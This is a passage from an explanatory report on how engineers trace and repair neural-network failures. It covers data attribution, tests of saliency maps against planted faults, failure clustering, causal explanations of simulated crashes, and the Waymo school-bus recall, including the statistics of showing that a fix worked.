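| GPT-2, fine-tuning | SOURCE, an approximation to MAGIC's calculation | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| GPT-2, fine-tuning | EK-FAC | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
| Language model (86 million weights), full training | MAGIC, with very large gradients cut down | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |
| Language model (152 million weights), 100 steps | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |

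MAGIC is far more accurate than earlier methods when the training is short or the model is small. Its accuracy falls as more data are deleted, because its straight-line approximation works less well for larger changes. For ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues measured a score of 0.91 after deleting 1% of the data and 0.78 after deleting 5%. Most of the high scores for language models are for fine-tuning only, so they don't cover faults in the data from the original training.

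Long training runs are a serious obstacle to tracing a failure back to the training data. In Lee and colleagues' full run of 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards through training. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the full run, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Shrinking the gradient made the scores finite but left them close to chance, though this result rests on only 12 retrained models for each of two seeds.

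*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in related methods that also follow the training run. Many of these methods assume a simpler rule for updating the weights than AdamW, which most modern training uses. Assuming AdamW instead raised the correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one GPT-2 test, and from 0.16 to 0.28 in a test on a Llama model with a billion weights. These are the effects of leaving an example out of a single training step, so the correlations are not comparable with the LDS. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training, which fits Lee and colleagues' experience.

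The computation needed depends on how many failures an engineer wants to explain. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each test case takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Many developers could manage that for one false match, but 500 would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. SPELL reduces this by measuring weighted combinations of test cases in each backward pass. Using 50 passes for 500 pictures saves 90% of the passes, but lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS) by more than 60%. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proposes a scheme that does its heavy computation before anyone chooses a test case. That would suit an investigator, who cannot know in advance which failure will matter, but the paper's experiments used microgpt, a miniature language model.

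Lee and colleagues also found, more importantly for repairs, that changing the random seed, the batch size or the update rule almost completely changed the ranking of individual blocks of training text, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Only patterns across whole families of examples, such as worked solutions or single arithmetic facts, persisted. Although the models were small and the task was artificial, a list of the examples that made one model fail may be accurate for that model but a poor guide to what its successor will learn. Engineers could average the scores over several runs, which would take several times as much computation, or look for a kind of example that repeatedly ranks near the top.

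### What the scores leave out

Attribution methods can only score examples that are in the training set. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, a model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the influence scores ranked the four remaining children first, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. This ranking was useful evidence, but all four records were correct. An engineer would still have to infer that the model failed because the other 20 were missing.

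Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, look for new training data instead of tracing failures to the existing data. They took pictures that an ImageNet classifier had got wrong, searched about 950,000 Flickr pictures for similar ones, and retrained the classifier with these added. Accuracy on other pictures that the original classifier had got wrong rose from 0% to 29.6%. Adding random Flickr pictures from the same categories raised it to 20.2%, so the search for similar ones accounts for only about nine percentage points. Part of the rise may also be random variation between runs.

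Most methods estimate the effect of a group of examples by adding up their individual scores, which can miss joint effects. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that choosing the top-ranked examples ignores the interactions between them. For example, the scores of Lee and colleagues' worked solutions averaged close to zero, because helpful and harmful ones nearly cancelled out. Yet when Lee and colleagues continued training without any worked solutions, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. The comparison between the scores and the deletion is imperfect, because the scores covered 100 training steps while the deletion lasted much longer, and because the test problems had the same format as the worked solutions.

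*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) offers a partial remedy by adding a correction for groups, which improved the estimates for linear models. Another partial remedy, for cases like Alice's, is Psi, a tool by Chakarov and colleagues. It considers many alternative labellings of the training set and estimates how often changing one example's label would alter the model's answer. If three of the five cars already have the right label, correcting a fourth may change the answer, so each car gets a score above zero even though no single correction works on the original data. In their tests, correcting the labels with the highest scores improved the model until the scores fell below 0.28, and further changes made it worse. But Psi handles only logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which are much simpler than deep networks.

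Attribution can also mislead when the fault lies in the training code or settings rather than the data, because the method will still produce a ranking of training examples. An engineer therefore has to inspect the top-ranked examples for actual defects, correct any they find, and retrain.

### Face and driving data

None of the scores above comes from a face recognition or driving model. Robotics is closer to driving, because some robots, like some driving systems, learn by imitating recorded behaviour. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's performance, to help decide which new demonstrations to collect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies influence functions to robots. Driving systems are likely to have far more training data than robots, and the results on long training runs are a reason to be cautious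 about extending these methods to driving.

In principle, the methods work on any number that changes smoothly with the network's weights. For a missed cyclist, this could be the detector's confidence that a cyclist is present, and for a false match, the similarity score between the shopper's image and the watchlist photograph. The engineer would then learn which training faces had raised that score. These faces would usually belong to other people, so the list might help to repair the network but would do little to help the shopper contest the match.

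MAGIC requires access to the training data and the ability to rerun the training or reload its intermediate states. Quirke and colleagues point out that anyone who has only a finished model can apply such methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves. A police force or carmaker that buys a trained network would therefore have to ask the supplier to trace a failure back to the original training data.

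## Do explanation tools find the fault?

Engineers who cannot access the training data can still examine the finished model and the inputs it got wrong. Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image, by how much it contributed to the output. Some other tools compare many failures to find what they have in common, and others change part of an input and run the model again. Researchers have tested several of these tools by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the tool, or a person using it, finds the fault.

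### Gradient heat maps and Shapley values

Take an invented cyclist detector with two features, each between 0 and 1. The first, w, measures how clearly wheels appear in the picture, and the second, m, how clearly a painted cycle-lane marking appears. The detector reports a cyclist if its score exceeds 0.5:

score = min(1, 0.8w + 0.6m)

This detector wrongly gives an empty road with a clear marking a score of 0.6, so the car brakes for a cyclist who isn't there. An engineer who doesn't know about the fault examines a picture of a real cyclist in a marked lane, where w and m are both 1 and the score is 1.

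A gradient heat map shows how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly. For a picture with clear wheels and no marking, the gradient is 0.8 for the wheels and 0.6 for the marking. For the engineer's picture, both gradients are zero because the sum 0.8 + 0.6 is so far above the cap of 1 that a small change to either feature doesn't affect the score. The map is blank even though both features matter. In a real network, a program computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass and colours each pixel accordingly.

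Shapley values can divide the credit for an output among features as well as among training examples. They require a baseline, which here is a picture that has neither feature and scores 0. The calculation adds the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution.

| Order | Gain from wheels | Gain from marking |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
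| Marking first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two values add up to 1, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. Attribution methods with this property are called complete. SHAP, a popular tool, approximates the values for pictures with many pixels. Integrated gradients, another complete method, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the picture. It gives 0.57 for the wheels and 0.43 for the marking.

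Either result should make the engineer suspicious, since a road marking is not part of a cyclist. But a real heat map has thousands of scores and no labels such as "marking". She must also be able to trust that the map reflects what the network learned.

### Does the heat map depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If the heat map stays the same, it does not depend on the trained weights and cannot help anyone debug the network. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

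When the network's weights were made random, the heat maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should. The heat maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that outlines objects without any training.

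Integrated gradients produced a heat map in which the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network's layers. But the correlation between the old and new scores, with their plus and minus signs kept, fell to zero almost at once. An engineer who looked only at the heat map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation, even though the network was ruined.

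Later work defends some of the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the pictures used. When the pictures contain several objects and only one determines the label, guided backpropagation highlights the right object for a trained network and gives a visibly different map for a random network, so it passes, as plain gradients do. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, and passing is still only weak evidence in its favour, because a heat map can respond to the weights without pointing to a fault.

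### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by building faulty models on purpose. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then compared the heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. On a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. In a more lenient comparison, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

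Most methods therefore revealed the background fault, but they were much worse at revealing wrong labels. When the researchers swapped 10% of the labels, the heat maps for the mislabelled pictures were very similar (0.73 to 0.99) to those from a model trained with the right labels. This makes sense, since a network can use the same pixels of a bird to call it a bird or a dog. A heat map would probably not have led Alice to her five mislabelled cars.

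When the team reset the upper layers of a trained network, the maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods again barely changed. Heat maps could also look normal when the model was given the wrong kind of input. For pictures of clothing, some maps from a network trained on ImageNet resembled those from a network trained on clothing, even though the two networks ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

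The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median rating of a sound model was 4 with gradient maps and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models with wrong labels or reset weights much more firmly, but mainly because they could see the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on heat maps in a task where they cannot judge the answers themselves.

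### Faults that nobody suspects

In the test with birds and dogs, the researchers knew that the background was the problem. An engineer investigating a real failure often has no particular cause in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore studied these two situations separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. The network learned to use the tag. They repeated this with knee X-rays and dog breeds, and with two other signals, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

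A model counted as contaminated if adding the signal to an ordinary picture changed the prediction to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. The table shows how similar the models' heat maps for tagged pictures are to an ideal map that marks only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture.

| Method | Hand X-rays, contaminated model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, contaminated model | Dogs, normal model |
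|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it. For dogs, they match the tag almost equally well in both cases, and the gradient map matches it slightly better for the normal model, which does not rely on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have little reason to conclude that the model used it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the blur.

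To imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared the two models' heat maps for pictures without the tag. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the contamination, but their figures are less decisive than that. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is roughly what the researchers call weak, so the maps did differ. Still, an engineer normally has only one of the two models and could not tell from its maps that a tag was to blame.

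The study also covered influence functions and TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as "hospital tag". TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised false alarms less often than the heat maps. In an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. These are both groups' median ratings of contaminated dog-breed models, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

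| Explanation | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the contaminated model. The other explanations made participants somewhat more cautious, but not always for good reason. Without the warning, influence functions also lowered the median rating of a normal model from 4 to 3.

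Some heat map methods work better than others, which partly answers the criticism of heat maps. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients did better than the plain version on a model with a planted spurious correlation. Its separate tests of faithfulness, which do not require a planted fault, were consistent with that result. Still, the researchers knew which correlation to look for. Heat maps seem more useful for following up a suspicion than for forming one, and even then they need a check. To establish which models relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues added it to pictures and counted how often the prediction changed, rather than relying on heat maps.

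### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these problems are inherent in the methods rather than the result of poor engineering. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its attribution scores are the sums of theirs. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, even in common tasks such as identifying spurious features or predicting the effect of a small change to the input.

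The cyclist detector helps show why. Suppose a second detector uses the formula 0.6w + 0.4m. For the cyclist in the marked lane, it also gives a score of 1, with Shapley values of 0.6 for the wheels and 0.4 for the marking. But it scores an empty marked lane at 0.4, below the threshold, so the car does not brake. The two detectors therefore have identical Shapley values for the cyclist picture, even though only the first has the fault. Running both on a picture of an empty marked lane would reveal the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which is to define exactly what you want to know about the model and then evaluate it repeatedly on suitable inputs.

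The theorem shows only that these methods can fail, not that they usually do, and it does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising for simple scores to misrepresent a highly complex function. Its own theorems show that standard attribution fails even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features together instead of one by one.

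A practical drawback of repeated evaluation is that the engineer has to think of the empty lane before she can test it, and a single failure may not suggest it to her.

### Grouping failures by what they share

If the detector had made fifty false alarms, and forty of them had shown an empty cycle lane, the engineer would probably have thought of the lane. A slice is a set of inputs with something in common, and slice discovery is the search for slices in which a model makes unusually many errors. Pandora, Nushi and colleagues' tool for picture captions, relied partly on crowdworkers to describe the pictures. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a tool that replaced the crowdworkers with a second neural network.

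This second network was trained on pictures altered to mislead it, which tends to make its internal features easier for people to recognise. Barlow runs each picture through it and records the values in its next-to-last layer. For each category, Barlow selects the 20 features most informative about whether the model under investigation was right, and fits a small decision tree that uses them to predict that model's errors. To show what a feature stands for, it displays the pictures in which the feature is strongest, heat maps of where the feature appears, and copies of the pictures altered to exaggerate it.

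A standard ImageNet classifier, for example, got 31% of purses wrong. Barlow found a feature that people would recognise as a buckle. Pictures in which this feature was weak had an error rate of 42% and accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses. When the classifier labelled a picture as a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog, it was wrong 21% of the time overall but 32% of the time if the collar feature was weak.

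Singla and colleagues counted a group of pictures as important if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the category's average and it contained more than a fifth of the category's errors. Decision trees with a single question found an important group for 60% of categories when they sorted pictures by their true label, but for only 21% when they sorted them by the model's prediction. Trees with up to three questions found one for 90% and 65% of categories, respectively. Some of these groups may be flukes, because a search through many features will find a few patterns by chance. An engineer should check a group on new pictures before acting on it.

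People could usually understand the groups. In a test, 312 crowdworkers found most of 1,200 features reasonably easy to describe, and they most often chose the heat maps as the most helpful part of the display. Heat maps may therefore help people name a pattern even if they are unreliable for finding one. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then used Barlow for an hour each. All could describe at least one of the two groups they examined, and ten could describe both, although the researchers had chosen the first group from those that crowdworkers found easy. One participant realised that a feature linked to errors on seat belts seemed to detect hair.

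The practitioners most often proposed collecting more data. The sessions ended with a survey, so the study does not show whether more data would have reduced the errors. The patterns are only correlations, as Singla and colleagues stress, and so are Pandora's findings.

Fahmy (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, applied clustering to seven networks from the car industry, including networks that estimate where a person is looking or how they are holding their head. His thesis, written in collaboration with the company IEE, describes three tools:

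- HUDD computes how relevant each neuron was to each failure and groups the images with similar patterns. It then selects new images close to those groups for retraining.
- SAFE groups the images using features from a different, already trained network. It does not need access to the inside of the failing network, so it would suit a carmaker whose supplier keeps the model secret.
- SEDE uses a simulator to generate images like those in a group, and describes the group as a rule about the simulator's settings.

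Fahmy calls the groups "root cause clusters", but they are not root causes by the definition used here. A cluster of images showing heads turned far to the left shows when the network fails, but not why. Fahmy also planted known kinds of failure and compared many combinations of techniques. With some combinations, more than 90% of the images in an average cluster came from the same planted kind, and some combinations found more than 90% of the planted kinds. Natural failures may overlap more than planted ones, which would make them harder to separate.

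The best evidence that groups lead to repairs comes from data in tables, not images. *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, 2025) retells how an earlier tool, MMD, showed engineers at Facebook that a model for linking bugs to code changes often failed on long crash reports from iPhones. The engineers gave the model more features, and its errors decreased.

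But MMD is slow. On about 50,000 code changes, it took 37 minutes to find a rule for when a model wrongly predicted merge conflicts (clashes between programmers' edits). Only 19% of the cases that fitted the rule were errors, and the rule covered 44% of all errors. The newer tool, MMDFast, which first picks out the three most informative features, took less than two seconds. Of the cases that fitted its rule, 34% were errors, and the rule covered 62% of all errors. As the models for this task are about 95% accurate, a case that fits the new rule is roughly seven times as likely as average to be an error. The model is still correct on two-thirds of the flagged cases, so the rule is a place to start looking. The same approach could work on cars' records of speed, weather and time of day, but Eberlein and colleagues did not test this.

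### Changing the input and running the model again

An engineer who suspects a cause can change it and see whether the failure disappears. When several elements contribute, whether one is enough to produce a detection is a separate question from whether removing it prevents the detection. The cyclist detector reports a cyclist when shown only the wheels (0.8) or only the marking (0.6), so either is sufficient, and the engineer must remove both from the picture to prevent the detection.

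*Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepCover, a tool that searches for a set of pixels sufficient for the classifier to give its original answer. DeepCover makes 2,000 copies of a picture, each with randomly chosen pixels masked, and records whether the classifier's answer changes. It then ranks the pixels with formulas that software engineers use to rank suspicious lines of code, and restores them in that order until the original answer returns. On composite pictures for which the researchers knew the right explanation, DeepCover was 76.7% accurate, about 6% better than the next best tool. It also located the hidden triggers in networks that someone had tampered with.

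DeepCover works the same way whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong, so a person must still decide whether the pixels it finds should matter. The images it masks are also unlike anything in ordinary training data, and the classifier's answer may change for that reason alone. In driving, engineers can avoid this problem by removing whole objects from a simulated scene.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, by Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, does this with a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. The researchers treat the network as a black box and define two kinds of explanation for a crash:

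- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash on an otherwise empty track. Engineers can use it to reproduce the failure and create more examples of it.
- A necessary explanation, introduced earlier, is here a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash.

In one of their scenes, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although these two alone would not cause it. An engineer who had found only the first set might have wrongly blamed obstacle 3.

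Finding these sets can take many simulations. If there are 19 obstacles and the one the car hits stays in place, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations to remove. The researchers' algorithm first tries 50 random removals and gives each obstacle a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest removal that includes the obstacle and changes the outcome. For example, an obstacle scores ½ if the smallest such removal takes out two obstacles. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes, and puts back any whose removal made no difference.

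They tested it on 15 kinds of track in two simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with 100 crashes for each. The algorithm always required fewer simulations than a search that tries the smallest sets first. With 19 obstacles, the reduction ranged from 62% on one LiteRacer track (110 simulations instead of 286) to 5% on a curved MetaDrive track (324 instead of 340).

The researchers then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene in which the car avoids the original crash. With 400 simulations for each crash, both their method and randomly moving the obstacles always succeeded in LiteRacer. In MetaDrive, their method succeeded more often than random changes or DeCaF, an existing tool, though not every time. Its scenes were also closer to the original in almost every setting, which makes it easier to see what prevented the crash. On mixed MetaDrive tracks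 with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random changes.

These explanations are limited as diagnoses. Yaacov and colleagues count a crash into a different obstacle as a different outcome, so a necessary explanation may only replace one crash with another. The method also requires a simulator in which the real failure can occur. As in the parked van example, engineers must still find the weakness that the obstacles exposed.

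### Reading concepts inside the network

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) look inside the network to get closer to the weakness. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a label. They convert the encoder's numbers into the form used by CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP can compare pictures with words, so they can check whether the encoder's numbers for a truck are closer to "metallic" than to "ears".

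The same translation helps to locate an error. Suppose the classifier labels a truck as a ship, while CLIP recognises the truck from the original picture. The researchers then give CLIP the classifier's translated numbers in place of the picture. If CLIP still recognises a truck, the encoder has probably kept the necessary information and the head has misused it. If not, the encoder is probably at fault. For a classifier with ten categories, about 40% of ordinary errors came from the encoder and 60% from the head. On pictures slightly altered to fool the classifier, 90% of the errors came from the encoder.

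This distinction could save a lot of work because the head in their network is a single layer, which engineers could retrain with much less computation than the encoder. Comparing the concepts in correctly and incorrectly classified trucks might also suggest which new pictures to collect. According to the researchers' accuracy figures, the same comparison detected about 80% of errors while the classifier was running, so it could warn of a failure before anyone has repaired its cause.

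However, the method relies on CLIP, which is itself an opaque model, and on an accurate translation between the two networks. If the translation loses information about a truck's wheels, an error in the head will look like an error in the encoder. Retraining only the head on the pictures with supposed head errors, then testing it on new pictures, would show whether the method had located the errors correctly. Hu and colleagues leave retraining and repair to future work.

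## How does anyone know that a fix has worked?

After finding a likely cause, an engineer still has to change the system and show that the failure has stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, thought it had done both in November 2025, after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

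### The release that made cars pass school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, its driver switches on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US regulator, NHTSA, explains why its cars sometimes failed to do so. Waymo's driving software already had features to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

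This is a real case of entanglement between components, since by Waymo's account the older features did not cause this behaviour until the predictions changed. Restoring the old predictions would presumably have stopped the failure. Waymo instead changed the car's priorities, so that it no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. If the diagnosis is right, this was the better choice, because a later change to the predictions could have made the older features cause the same behaviour again.

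Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped on a side street next to a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. Waymo's report does not name a city, so these may be the same event. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the news and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been other such incidents.

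In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why their cars were passing more school buses and identified the conflict with the older features. On 30 October, a safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The diagnosis is unusually complete, because Waymo names the release, the change and the mechanism, and the repair follows from the mechanism. But this is the company's own account, and its report doesn't include the evidence behind the diagnosis or say how many incidents it explains.

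### Violations after the update

On 5 December Waymo announced that it would file a recall. It believed that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). Authorities in Texas had asked the company to suspend service in school districts, but it declined (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

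The Austin school district had already complained that the problem continued. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a repost of a news story, mentions at least five incidents after Waymo said it had issued an update, and another on 1 December involving a bus that was loading children. The rollout took 12 days, so some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the one on 1 December. In its recall report, filed on 10 December, Waymo listed 12 citations related to the behaviour it had diagnosed, the last on 14 November. So if the district was right about 1 December, Waymo either knew of no citation for that incident or attributed it to something else.

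Another incident took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash. Two days later the district reported that another Waymo car had passed a bus on a special-needs route.

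On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March 2026". The Austin district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. But *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, points out that NHTSA's own total is confidential.

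Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the whole fleet had received the update. NHTSA is still investigating why, and whether the remedy was adequate, and the NTSB has not announced a probable cause.

The remedy may have worked even if most of the incidents happened after it. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished the update, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. If there had been ten incidents in the first two months and fifteen in the following year, 60% would have happened after the remedy, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.25.

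Waymo's reply weakens this favourable reading. If the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, the later incidents, which are the majority, happened within four and a half months at most, and the monthly rate in that period fell by at most slightly more than half. The true improvement could be larger if the cars were meeting more buses than before, or if people reported more incidents once the problem was in the news.

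### One visible failure, several causes

The January incident shows how a failure can continue after one of its causes has been removed. The car had stopped, and nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that it was trying to clear the way for the bus. It drove on after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer, and changing the software's priorities would not correct that mistake. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered wrongly. The video may have been unclear, the question confusing, or the assistant careless.

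This incident could also have more than one root cause. A correct answer from the assistant would have prevented it, and so would a rule that a car never passes an extended stop arm based on a single assistant's answer. A company that only retrained its assistants would reduce the number of wrong answers, but its cars would still depend on the assistants just as much.

A third possibility is that a car fails to recognise the bus or its signals. All three kinds of failure look the same in footage from the bus's camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet passes a bus 20 times in 10,000 encounters, 12 times to clear the way, 5 because of a wrong answer and 3 because the software misses the signals. Eliminating the first cause lowers the total to 8, but weakening all three could do the same. Someone who counts only the violations cannot tell which the engineers did.

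The engineers can find out by sorting the remaining failures by cause. If the log of a later incident shows that the car again moved off to clear the way, the repair did not work. If it shows that an assistant gave a wrong answer, the repair may have worked, but another fault needs fixing. NHTSA asked Waymo for this kind of evidence on 3 December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested the causes of each incident and, along with the video, the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users.

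A repair can increase the failures from another cause. A car that no longer drives off by itself waits longer at the bus and may consult a remote assistant more often, which gives the assistant more chances to answer wrongly. There is no public evidence that this happened at Waymo, but because it could happen, engineers cannot predict how many failures will remain by subtracting the failures the repair addressed from the total.

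### How many clean encounters are enough?

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says a problem is fixed. Part of the answer is statistical.

Suppose a repaired car fails in a fraction p of its encounters with stopped school buses, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

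(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n encounters without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean run that long less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean encounters, she can say that the rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean encounters. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would take 30 weeks to reach that number, and longer if a failure occurred.

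| Failures observed in n encounters | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

A system that is barely good enough will rarely pass such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

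The amount of evidence needed also depends on the claim. If cars had been illegally passing one school bus in a hundred before the update, a few hundred encounters without a violation would be good evidence of an improvement, but they would not show that the cars were safe around children. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at a third standard, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The five other vehicles in Austin suggest that this standard is not demanding. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but he does not show the calculation there.

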